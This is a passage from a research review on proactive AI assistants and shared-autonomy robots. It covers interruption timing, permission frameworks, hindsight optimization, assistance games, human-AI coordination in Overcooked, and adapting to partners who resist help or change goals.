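All these methods need a good estimate of whether the person wants help now. In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can make that estimate from real computer use. They recorded more than 500 hours of screen activity, mostly from students, and divided it into 28,528 events. In about a quarter of these, the person was using an AI system. Given the previous five minutes of activity, a model had to predict whether the person was about to seek AI help and, if so, what for.

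With prompting alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest accuracy on timing, at 64%. Judging from the scores, people sought help in about half of the test moments, so random guessing would get 50%. Most models interrupted too often. GPT-4o-mini, when prompted to reason step by step, caught 99.5% of the moments when people wanted help, but 44% of its interruptions were unwanted. The F1 score combines the share of interruptions that were wanted with the share of moments when people wanted help that the model caught. GPT-4o-mini still tied for the highest F1 score, at 71%, but a system that interrupted every time would get about 67%.

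The best model named the right category of request 38% of the time. Looking up information made up 35% of the AI use in the data, so always guessing that category might do almost as well. The model's best similarity score against the person's actual request was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scores don't establish Tang and colleagues' conclusion that timing is easier to predict than content, because the timing task has two possible answers and the content task has many.

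Training on real behaviour helped more than clever prompting. The small model Llama-3.1-8B improved from 57% to 74% on timing after training on 741 real examples, but only to 62% after training on as many synthetic ones. One likely reason is that real people turned to AI in bursts with long gaps between them, a pattern that simulated users barely reproduced. However, the data records only when people sought help, so a suggestion that someone would have welcomed but hadn't thought to ask for counts as a mistake.

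Horvitz returned to timing in a study of physical work, *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used recordings of people following instructions through a mixed-reality headset, for example to make a badge or a notebook. The assistant in the recordings had waited for the person to say they were ready for the next step. The researchers tested whether AI models could tell when each of 1,179 steps was complete, so that the assistant could move on unprompted.

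Querying a model every second and counting its correct answers can hide a serious failure. Suppose a step takes 20 seconds and the person finishes it in the last two. A model that wrongly answers "done" at second five and is right at every other second has an accuracy of 95%. In use, the assistant would have given the next instruction at second five, while the person was still busy, and later correct answers couldn't undo that. Andrist and colleagues therefore also counted how often the assistant would have moved on at the wrong time, and how much of the avoidable waiting it would have saved.

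| Method | Accuracy per query | Steps with a wrong move | Avoidable waiting saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video every second | 82.6% | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.4, image every second | 78.0% | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.1, image every second | 77.0% | 37.4% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check | – | 11.0% | 31.9% |
| Expert's time for the step | – | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Expert's time plus 10 seconds | – | 18.7% | 23.6% |

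The most accurate method would have moved on at the wrong time in almost half of the steps. The two GPT models had nearly the same accuracy and saved about the same time, but the older one made almost twice as many wrong moves. In the method with the best balance, Gemini estimated how long a step would take, checked again when that time was up, and then either moved on or made a new estimate. Few of the other methods beat a simple timer based on an expert's speed. The study used recordings, so nobody experienced the interruptions, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. Andrist and colleagues suggest that an assistant could also ask whether the person is ready, which is Horvitz's middle option.

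*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which covers a workshop about information search, reaches the same conclusion about evaluation and notes that a response can be correct but mistimed. It also proposes "interruption budgets", which are similar to the limit on questions in PACT.

Many assistants couldn't act at the right moment even if they could identify it, because they process one turn at a time. They wait for the user to finish and take in nothing new while they answer. *Interaction Models*, a May 2026 announcement from Thinking Machines Lab, describes a research preview of a model that listens, watches and speaks at once. It alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of input and producing 200 milliseconds of output, so it can interrupt a speaker or comment on something it sees. A second model does slower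 reasoning in the background. On a turn-taking test, the new model responded after 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.57 for the fastest competitor. The lab also built tests that give credit only if the model says the right thing at the right time. Very long sessions and poor connections remain difficult.

### Who is allowed to step in

In many workplaces, the best moment to act also depends on permission. The robot might be free to fetch bandages but need approval to open the medicine cabinet. Designers often enforce such rules outside the planner, by switching the robot between fixed modes. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, AAMAS 2026) makes them part of the planning problem. The idea comes from Pilot Authorization and Control of Tasks, a scheme for military pilots that is also abbreviated to PACT but is unrelated to the method above.

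*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) gives a fuller account, which adds two variables to the task state: how control is divided and how much attention the person has to spare. The robot can carry out an action, advise it, request authorisation or do nothing. The person can respond to a proposal, ask for advice or take over. A function takes each combination of moves, along with the division of control and the person's attention, and returns the kind of interaction that follows or rules the combination out. If the robot requests authorisation, it acts if the person approves, and the person takes control if they refuse. If the robot gives advice, the person acts whether or not they accept it. If the person isn't paying attention, a fallback routine can start instead.

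The result is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard planning algorithms can solve it. Unlike Horvitz's rule, which evaluates one decision at a time, this planner can also account for how asking a question now will affect the person's attention and authority later.

An example with three bridges illustrates the trade-off. A short-sighted person acting alone picks the safe bridge, worth about 17, while the robot acting alone picks another, worth about 120. The third bridge is worth 132, but only if the person accepts the robot's advice and steers the robot across. A person who rejects the advice takes the safe bridge. Advising is better than acting alone only if the person is at least 90% likely to accept. Advice is worth 126 with an attentive person who accepts 95% of the time, but about 40 with a distracted one who accepts 20% of the time. These figures value the safe bridge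 by the person's short-sighted standard, but using the robot's longer view would lower the threshold only to 89%.

By this reasoning, the robot has a reason to act alone when its supervisor is distracted, so the rules on permission matter most then. The framework can express such rules, but someone has to write them. It also assumes that the robot can observe the person's attention. Shekhar and colleagues tested it only in a simulated grid, with a formula in place of a real person's decision to accept. The framework doesn't include a belief about what the person is trying to achieve. The planner would need that belief in its state to decide whether to ask which kit is on the table.

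## How can it help before it knows the goal?

When the robot is 73% sure that the person is packing a first-aid kit, it should ask, according to Horvitz's rule. It could instead fetch the tape, which belongs in both kits, and work out the goal from the person's next few movements. Much of the research on this kind of help concerns *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a machine both act towards the person's goal, often through one device. In a typical example, a disabled person steers a robotic arm by joystick while software adds its own movements.

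### One goal or all of them

Most shared-autonomy systems predict a single goal and then assist with it. Some take over completely once they are confident enough. Others use *policy blending*, which Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa formalised in 2013:

movement = α × the robot's movement + (1 − α) × the person's movement

The robot's movement is the one that best serves the predicted goal, and α usually rises with the robot's confidence in that goal.

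Javdani and colleagues identify two weaknesses in blending. First, two good movements can combine into a bad one. If the person steers left around a post and the robot steers right, the average of the two movements hits the post. Second, the robot gives little or no help until it has settled on a goal, and in a cluttered scene that may not happen until the arm has almost arrived.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes an alternative in which the robot keeps a probability for every possible goal and never settles on one. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals.

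Suppose the robot at the packing table must choose its first errand now. The numbers below are illustrative, and each covers the errand and everything left to do afterwards. Fetching tape first makes the total route slightly longer than the best one, but the trip is useful for either kit.

| First errand | Cost if first-aid kit | Cost if tool kit | Expected cost at belief p in first aid |
|---|---|---|---|
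| Bandages | 4 | 8 | 8 − 4p |
| Tape | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrench | 8 | 4 | 4 + 4p |

Tape has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.25 and 0.75. In the earlier example, the robot should therefore set off for the tape after seeing one step to the left, when p is 0.73, but for the bandages if it has seen two, when p is 0.88.

A robot that always served the more likely kit would fetch the bandages at any belief above 0.5. At 0.6, its average loss would be 5.6, compared with 5 for fetching the tape. A robot that waited until it was 90% sure would still be waiting after the second step. Neither robot would fetch the tape first, because tape isn't the best first errand for either kit.

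### Hindsight optimization

The table simplifies the problem by assuming that the robot will know the kit once it finishes the first errand. An exact solution would have to account for every way the robot's belief might change later, which is intractable for an arm that moves continuously. Javdani and colleagues instead make the table's assumption at every step, an approximation called *hindsight optimization* or QMDP.

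The true cost-to-go of a belief b is:

V(b) = the minimum over strategies of (the sum over goals g of b(g) × the strategy's cost if the goal is g)

The robot needs one strategy that works reasonably well for all the goals, although that strategy can respond to what the person does later. Hindsight optimization swaps the minimum and the sum:

V_HS(b) = the sum over goals g of b(g) × (the minimum over strategies of the cost if the goal is g)

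Now the robot can use the best strategy for each goal, as if it were about to learn which goal is right. Learning the goal can't raise the expected cost, so V_HS(b) is never higher than V(b). The expression in the last bracket is V_g(x), the ordinary cost-to-go for a known goal.

The same swap gives a score for each action a that the robot could take after the person's input u:

Q(b, u, a) = the sum over goals g of b(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

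Here Q_g is the same kind of cost as in the inference formula, but for the robot's action instead of the person's. The robot picks the action with the lowest score. The last column of the table applies this formula to two goals.

Because of the swap, the robot never acts just to gain information. Suppose the two kits are equally likely, and the robot can also pause at a cost of 0.25 or ask at a cost of 0.5. Once the person answers, the remaining cost is 4 for either kit, so asking has a total cost of 4.5, which is better than fetching the tape. But the formula treats the kit as known after any action, including a pause, so it gives asking no advantage for revealing the kit and scores the pause at 4.25. The robot therefore pauses, and if the person does nothing either, it pauses again.

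Javdani and colleagues argue that this matters little for a joystick-controlled arm. The person steers all the time, so the robot keeps getting evidence about the goal without seeking it. To gather more, the robot would have to move the arm to places where different goals call for different inputs, which would probably frustrate the person. Their cost function also gives the robot no reason to pause, because far from the goals it assigns the same penalty to every moment, whether or not the arm moves.

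A small simulation also suggests that the approximation loses little. In *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent share nine errands in a maze with a simulated person. They compared a trained policy that could plan for changes in its own uncertainty with a rule similar to QMDP. The trained policy earned an average reward of 775, and the rule earned 765. Given the person's true intent, they earned 776 and 769, so about two thirds of the gap did not come from uncertainty about the person.

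To make the method fast enough for a real arm, Javdani and colleagues calculate Q_g as though the person will let go of the joystick and the robot will finish alone. With a simple distance-based cost, this gives a formula that the system can evaluate 50 times a second. If the robot's hand is exactly between two objects, no movement helps reach both, so the robot waits for the person to steer. If both objects are ahead, it moves forward even without evidence of which one the person wants.

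### Grasping, feeding and gift-wrapping

In the first user study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person grasped every object once with hindsight optimization and once with policy blending. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but felt less in control (p = 0.007). They tended to prefer blending, but the difference was not statistically significant. One person said they had learned to work faster with hindsight optimization but still didn't like "feeling it has a mind of its own."

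Some people who liked the constant help let the arm move towards all the objects by itself and gave it only enough input to pick one. Those who preferred blending often opposed the arm's movements. Javdani and colleagues suggest that these people had a different strategy in mind from the robot's. A mismatch like this can make a robot act in ways its partner doesn't expect, even when it has the right goal.

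Grasping was fairly easy without help, so the 2017 paper added a harder task. Twenty-three able-bodied people used a robotic arm to spear one of three bites of food with a fork. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so people pressed a button to switch between three modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

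Blending helped only 31% of the time on average, and the first help came after 29.4 seconds. With hindsight optimization, the whole attempt averaged 18.5 seconds. The most tedious part was turning the fork to point down, which came first and was the same for every bite. Hindsight optimization started on it immediately, while blending left people to do it themselves and then helped with the easy part. However, the blending system based its confidence on the distance to the nearest target, so a different measure might have let it start sooner.

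People were faster and succeeded more often with hindsight optimization than with blending or direct control. Eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch modes when using it. Participants ranked it above blending, but the study found no significant difference in ranking between it and direct control, and people again felt less in control. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but many disliked having no choice of food, and one complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted."

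The method also had a fault that better goal inference wouldn't fix. When the camera misjudged the position of a bite, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. Javdani and colleagues suggest reducing the assistance when the system detects such a conflict.

In the third study, the robot had its own task. Twenty-eight people each tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot stamped the lids, and the person and robot couldn't work on the same box at once. With hindsight optimization, the robot moved towards boxes that the person probably wouldn't want next, and changed course if the person wanted the same box. A second version waited until it was 50% sure of the person's next box, then committed to a different one. A third version stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance.

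Among the 26 people in the analysis, collisions occurred in 12 trials with the fixed order, 8 with the version that predicted and committed, and none with hindsight optimization. People spent 0.46 seconds idle with hindsight optimization, compared with 1.62 seconds with the fixed order. But the whole job took longer with hindsight optimization, at 65.9 seconds, compared with 60.6 for predicting and committing and 58.6 for the fixed order. The robot usually finished last, and continual replanning slowed it down. People's ratings depended on whether they had seen a collision, and the method made no significant difference beyond that.

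### Assistance games

All three studies gave the robot a few goals and a ready way to calculate the cost of each. But someone building a house could have any of an enormous number of designs in mind. An *assistance game* can describe both cases. It is a two-player game in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start.

In state s, the person takes action a_H and the assistant takes action a_R. Both then receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for whatever the person knows and the assistant doesn't, such as the design of the house. The assistant tries to maximize the expected total reward, so it has a reason to wait or ask when the information is worth the delay. Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal problem is an early version of this idea. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others introduced another version, "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning",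 in 2016.

Earlier work had solved such games with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one with more than 10^400, based on the building game Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both can place or break blocks of various types in a grid of 1,100 cells. Each correct change adds 1 to the score and each incorrect change subtracts 1, so placing a block immediately raises the expected score only if the assistant is more than half sure that it belongs there. Some work, such as digging the foundation, requires little knowledge of the design.

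PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned to build little or nothing because most of its early attempts were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can work out the result of any move from the rules, but an assistant doesn't know how the person will respond or which blocks are correct.

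AssistanceZero's network therefore uses the history of the game to predict the probability of each block type in every cell of the finished house, and of each action the person might take next. Like AlphaZero's network, it also identifies promising actions for the assistant and estimates the reward still to come.

The tree search uses these predictions to simulate possible futures:

1. It picks a promising action for the assistant and draws a likely action for the person.
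2. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses that the network considers possible.
3. It adds both actions to the simulated history, and the network updates its predictions.
4. It repeats these steps to look further ahead, then favours the actions that led to the most reward.

Because the predictions change during the simulation, the search can account for what the assistant will learn from the person and what it still won't know. Hindsight optimization, by contrast, assumes the assistant will learn everything at the next step. During training, the network learns to suggest the actions the search favoured.

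Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant with a simulated person in 1,000 games, using houses that were not in the training data. When building alone, the simulated person took 200 building actions on average and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the person took 158 actions and the pair completed 80% of the house. The assistant built 27% of the house itself. With the best PPO assistant, the person still took 191 actions. The assistant did just as well when tree search was turned off after training, so its benefit came from what the network had learned.

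The quality of the assistant also depended on how the person was simulated during training. Models of the person that only maximised reward built faster than real people, predicted their actions badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 games.

Sixteen new participants then tried the assistant. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a model fine-tuned to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. The researchers didn't tell them which partner they had. People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned model and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it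 learned from corrections. If it had placed several wrong blocks and the person broke one or two, it removed the others.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing than it looks from the scores. The fine-tuned model had only nine recorded games of expert help to imitate, although it had first trained on 10,000 simulated games of someone building alone. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots, because it was hard to apply to this game. The study shows that an assistance game can produce a useful partner at this scale, but not that it would produce a better chatbot.

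### When nobody has listed the goals

AssistanceZero used a collection of example houses to learn what people build, but few household tasks have a comparable set of examples. Recent shared-autonomy systems use foundation models (large models trained on broad data) to suggest what a person might want in an unfamiliar scene. Some also use them to produce the robot's movements.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to list plausible goals in the scene. Another call to a vision-language model chooses among them based on how the person has been steering. Casper makes several such calls in the background and announces a guess only when enough of them agree. If the person confirms the guess by pressing a key, the robot does that part of the task alone. Casper still predicts one goal before it acts, but nobody has to list the goals in advance.

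Thirteen people used Casper to operate a mobile robot in three household and office tasks. They succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% under direct control, took 219 seconds on average instead of 256, and reported a lower workload. Two older methods, which inferred the target from its distance to the gripper, succeeded only 40% and 45% of the time, less often than direct control. In one test, such a method selected a box of sweetener as the place to pour pasta because the gripper had moved closer to it, while Casper selected the pan.

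*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the uncertainty about the goal by having the person say it aloud. A vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements, does the reaching and carrying. Such models often interpret the task correctly but make mistakes when the robot has to grip or release something. When a detector predicts one of these moments, Assistron asks the person to help with a joystick. The person can also step in at any time.

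Assistron also improves on simple blending, which averages the person's joystick command with the model's movement after the model has chosen it. Assistron treats the command as imprecise evidence of the movement the person wants, and uses it to guide the model while the model is still generating the movement. In a test with a grape and a drawer, this gave shorter paths than averaging did.

In the full study, 17 novices tidied a table in five steps. The model alone completed 14% of the steps, Assistron 91% and direct joystick control 96%. Assistron took slightly longer than the joystick (324.5 seconds compared with 305.9) but needed the person's input for only 56.5% of that time. People found Assistron less tiring and rated it as quicker, but they trusted it less and were less likely to say that it did what they wanted.

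*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) again infers the goal from the joystick, but with a list of goals that changes during the task. It treats assistance as a *particle filter*, which tracks something hidden by keeping a set of guesses, reweighting them as evidence arrives and replacing them when the situation changes. Each guess is a goal, such as "open the oven". Once the oven is open, the list might include putting food in it.

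A language model proposes the goals in many parallel calls, and the system groups proposals that mean the same thing. It stops adding proposals when it estimates a 95% chance that the next one would already be on the list. The estimate is 1 minus the share of proposals that have come up only once. If 2 of 40 proposals match no others, the estimate is 1 − 2/40, or 95%. Goals that the model proposed more often start with more weight.

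The system then compares the person's steering with the movement each goal would require, and gives more weight to the goals that match. If the steering goes against every goal, the system doesn't help. Otherwise, it helps only when one goal's weight is above 0.8, and then only with α = 0.1, so the person can easily override it. The language model also writes the short programs that produce the robot's movements, and improves them using recordings of how the person did the task.

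Twelve people compared this system with direct control, Casper, and SAPS. SAPS combines joystick input with a vision-language-action model, and the person tells it the goal. Success rates and completion times with the new system were similar to those under direct control, but people spent less time steering, and 11 of the 12 preferred the new system. On unfamiliar tasks, the new system had no programs for the first attempt, so the person did all the work. By the third attempt, everyone succeeded with it, compared with about 67% with SAPS. Casper often guessed the wrong goal and interrupted people. It did worse than in its own study, although it ran on a different model here.

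Fu and colleagues' system tracks several goals but assists with only the most likely one. At the packing table, it would do nothing at a belief of 0.73, while hindsight optimization would already be fetching the tape. To combine such early help with an open-ended list of goals, the system would need a cost-to-go for every goal the language model proposes, but the programs the model writes produce only movements.

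## What if the partner adapts, resists or changes goal?

Javdani and colleagues' method assumes that the person has one fixed goal and ignores the robot. In practice, people adapt to the robot, refuse its help or change goals. To work with such people, a robot needs experience with many kinds of partner, or a model of how its current partner responds to it.

### Cooking with strangers

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses *Overcooked*, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. In the simplified research version, two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players the same points. The kitchens are so small that the chefs easily get in each other's way.

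Self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, works badly for training an AI chef to cooperate, although it produced programs that beat experts at Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explained why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In a competitive game, the program prepares for the opponent's best reply, so the opponent's mistakes can only help it, but in a cooperative game it relies on its partner's best reply. In their example, the program makes a move that would earn 8 points if the partner responded perfectly, but it earns 1 because the partner does something else.

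Agents trained with copies of themselves also develop arbitrary habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected both chefs to go round in one particular direction. People had no such rule, so the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a model to imitate the players, and then trained an agent to cook with that model. Sixty people then each played with one type of agent, and the agent trained with the imitation model scored significantly higher overall than agents trained only with other AI agents. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. The imitation model couldn't adapt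 to its partner, so the agent trained with it never learned to make use of a partner who adapts.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with a varied set of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting points so that they develop different habits. It saves three versions of each agent (untrained, half trained and fully trained) to represent different levels of skill. A new agent then trains with all 96 versions, which no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

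When paired with a simulated human partner, an agent that had trained with partners of varied skill helped its team make 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had trained only with fully skilled partners. In a study with 114 people, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than those trained through self-play or with an imitation model, and people preferred them as partners.

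Even 96 partners don't cover every style of play, so Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a generative model to produce new partners with styles between the recorded ones. Their best version used a small set of human games to make these partners more like people. In tests with 80 participants, it beat the best earlier methods by 60% in one complicated kitchen and 43% in another. In the harder kitchen, which offered a choice of soups, the best earlier method was trained with an imitation model. Human recordings may therefore be more useful than Strouse and colleagues' results suggested, at least when there are more ways to do the task.

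Liang and colleagues also point out that a team can score well even when the AI is a bad partner, because people make up for its faults by doing the work themselves. Simulated people are an even less reliable test. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitation models with the human games in Carroll and colleagues' data and found that the models covered only some of the ways people divided the cooking and deliveries.

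All these agents learned one kitchen at a time. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to handle any kitchen, because it would need more general ways of coordinating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) supported this idea. Its self-play agents practised in many kitchens and could then cook with new partners, including people, in kitchens they had never seen.

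Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. Their agent, CECP, also had to predict what the kitchen would look like at the next time step, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's move. Seventy-three people played one short game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others, even though four of them had trained on the test kitchens and CECP had trained on neither. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

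The researchers could read a rough estimate of the partner's skill from CECP's internal state, and CECP's behaviour varied with that skill. In one situation, the nearest pot needed two more onions and a pot further away needed one. CECP tended to finish the further pot when its partner was weak, but when its partner was strong it used the nearest pot and left the partner to bring the last onion. However, its internal state reflected a partner's general skill more than what that partner was about to do.

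*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise reports better coordination after training with varied, imperfect partners, in a test with 40 people in five *Overcooked* kitchens. But neither chef in the game can overrule the other, so these results provide little evidence about a partner who refuses help.

### Will this person accept an intervention?

In the earlier three-bridges example, the robot's best choice depended on how likely the person was to accept its advice, and the planner took that probability as given. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) introduced Bayes-POMCP, which estimates that probability during the task.

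In the game, a person steers a robot across a frozen lake, drawn as an 8-by-8 grid. If the robot steps on a slippery square, it falls into a hole, loses 10 points and returns to the start. The person can tell whether a square is slippery with 90% accuracy in clear air but only 40% in fog. The robot is 75% accurate in both, so neither should always be in charge.

Bayes-POMCP works as follows:

1. The person chooses a move. The robot can carry it out, stop it, or take over and make a different move. If it stops the person or takes over, it can also explain why.
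2. The person's next action shows whether they accept the intervention or oppose it, and the robot updates its belief about how likely they are to comply.
3. The robot simulates many ways the game could continue. In each, it draws a compliance rate from its belief and uses it to decide whether the simulated person goes along with an intervention. If they don't, they usually make the move that seems best for reaching the goal.
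4. The robot gives more simulations to the choices that have scored well so far, then picks the one with the highest average score.

The belief is a set of beta distributions, each with one count for acceptances and one for refusals. The estimated compliance rate is the acceptance count divided by the total. If both counts start at 1, the estimate starts at 0.5, rises to 0.67 if the person accepts one intervention, then falls to 0.33 if they refuse the next three. At that point the simulations will usually favour fewer interventions, because stopping someone who then insists on the same move achieves nothing.

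Before testing this method on people, Natarajan and colleagues studied how people react to different interventions. Thirty people played two rounds with each of five robots, and the analysis included 29 of them. One robot never intervened. The other four used the same simple rule to decide when to intervene, but either stopped the person or took over, with or without an explanation. Teams scored highest when the robot took over, and explanations made no significant difference to the score. But most people preferred the robot that stopped them and explained why, and most ranked the one that took over without explaining as their least favourite.

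The second study compared Bayes-POMCP with the simple rule and with a version of Bayes-POMCP designed to make the team fail. Twenty-eight new people took part, and the analysis included 25 of them. Bayes-POMCP earned the highest scores and the best ratings for trust and likeability. Seventeen people ranked it first, five preferred the simple rule, and three didn't answer.

The comparison with the simple rule matters most, because beating a saboteur proves little. But that rule also looked less far ahead than the planner, and Natarajan and colleagues tested their planner without the compliance model only in simulation. The results with people therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from estimating compliance. The participants came from a university campus and played only two rounds with each robot, which left little time for annoyance or trust to build up.

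A high compliance rate also doesn't show that the robot's interventions are good. Natarajan (2025), in *Adaptive Agents for Mixed-Initiative Human-AI Collaborations*, notes that people tend to rely too much on recommendations, even incorrect ones. When someone accepts every recommendation, the robot has more influence, but their acceptance doesn't show whether it is right.

### What the person thinks the robot is doing

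Bayes-POMCP models whether a person goes along with the robot, but not what the person thinks the robot is trying to do. That matters in cases like the shared cart, where the person may push in the same direction as the robot out of politeness.

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a fire that takes both an extinguisher and a hydrant to put out. The person is closer to the hydrant. If the AI expects the person to take the nearest tool whatever the AI does, it will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If it expects the person to watch and respond, it can set off for the hydrant. The person will see this and fetch the extinguisher, which is faster overall.

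To predict such a response, the AI applies inverse planning to its own moves, estimating which goal the person would infer from them. This estimate depends on how the person expects the AI to move. Yu and colleagues assume that people expect it to move as a person would, so they first trained a model to imitate human moves, using games played by 190 people. The model predicted 79% of the moves in new data, compared with 45% for a model that always took the shortest path.

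In a second experiment, 300 people watched short sequences of moves and guessed where each player was going. When the AI took the shortest path or copied human movement, the viewers were right 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. They did much better when the researchers had trained the AI to make its goal easy to infer.

The main experiment paired each of 400 people with one of five AI partners. The two players scored if they reached matching targets on a grid without colliding, but they couldn't communicate. The AI that modelled people's beliefs about its goal scored significantly higher than all the others, including Fictitious Co-Play and an AI that modelled only how people move.

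Modelling people's beliefs can backfire if the person isn't watching the AI. With a simulated partner who inferred the AI's goal, the AI that modelled those beliefs scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the one that modelled only movement. With a partner who ignored the AI, the belief-modelling AI scored 0.58 and the movement-only one 0.63. The belief-modelling AI's success with real people suggests that enough of them were paying attention, which is more likely on a small grid with nothing else to do than in a busy storeroom. The model also assumes that people keep interpreting the AI in the same way, although they may get better at it with practice.

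Language models can't yet be relied on to infer what a partner is thinking. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans' ALMANAC* that six models had limited success at inferring people's thoughts as they worked together on a map.

### When the goal changes

A robot that assumes a fixed goal can still detect a change of mind, but slowly. In the earlier example with β = 1, if the person takes two steps towards the first-aid kit, remembers that they need a tool kit and takes two steps back, the robot's belief that they want the first-aid kit returns only to 0.5. The robot takes longer to accept the new goal the longer the person has pursued the old one.

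The simplest remedy is to allow for a possible change before each update:

expected b(new goal) = the sum over old goals of P(new goal | old goal) × b(old goal)

If the robot assumes a 5% chance of a switch at every step, the same four steps lower its belief that the first-aid kit is the goal to 0.18. However, this assumption also prevents the robot from ever being quite as sure of a goal that hasn't changed. Jain and Argall used this approach for shared control in 2018.

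Forgetting the past gradually is a crude solution when old work is still useful. If the person has already packed tape, it belongs in the tool kit too, but the bandages don't. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a method that works out which earlier actions still count. They tested it on cooking, where a person might start one recipe and finish another:

1. The robot keeps up to three candidate sets of the person's past actions and adds each new action to all of them.
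2. It compares each set with a bank of ways to make the known recipes. If none of the sets fits any recipe, the robot concludes that the person has changed goal.
3. It then looks for earlier actions that could belong to the same recipe as the newest one. It drops the most specialised actions first, because an action common to many recipes is more likely to be useful for the new one.
4. It looks a few turns ahead and favours actions that would help with many of the remaining recipes.

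The last step also helps the robot identify the goal. Nobody can repeat an action in this task, so if the robot does the jobs common to the possible goals, the person is left with the ones that reveal what they are making. At the packing table, the robot would fetch the tape and leave the person to pick up the bandages or the wrench. Hindsight optimization might choose the same errand for its low expected cost, without considering how informative the person's next move would be.

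Ghose and colleagues tested their robot with simulated people who switched from one recipe to another, covering 870 combinations. After the switch, the robot settled on the right recipe sooner than Jain and Argall's method did, and the team wasted fewer steps. Both results held when the simulated person made a mistake 10% of the time, which matters because a mistake can look like a change of goal.

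In a demonstration on a real robot, a person started making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the person put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, while the older method didn't detect it until the final step. This was a single demonstration, and the person was one of the researchers. The newer method also requires a list of possible goals and strict turn-taking, and the robot needs 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action.

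### Leading the person to a better plan

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should sometimes try to change a person's goal instead of just inferring it and helping them reach it. In their example, someone steers a robotic arm towards the left of two bottles, but the robot has information that the right one is a better choice, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. If the person is willing to change, the robot should keep moving towards the right bottle. If they insist on the left one, it should give in, because continued resistance could make them lose trust in it.

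The robot doesn't know in advance which kind of person it is working with, so it estimates their *adaptability*, α (different from the α in policy blending). When the person sees that the robot is pursuing a different goal, they switch to it with probability α and otherwise keep their own. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of two partners turning a table, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. At α = 1 the person almost certainly switches to the robot's direction, and at α = 0 they never do. The model assumes that people judge the robot's goal only from its last few moves.

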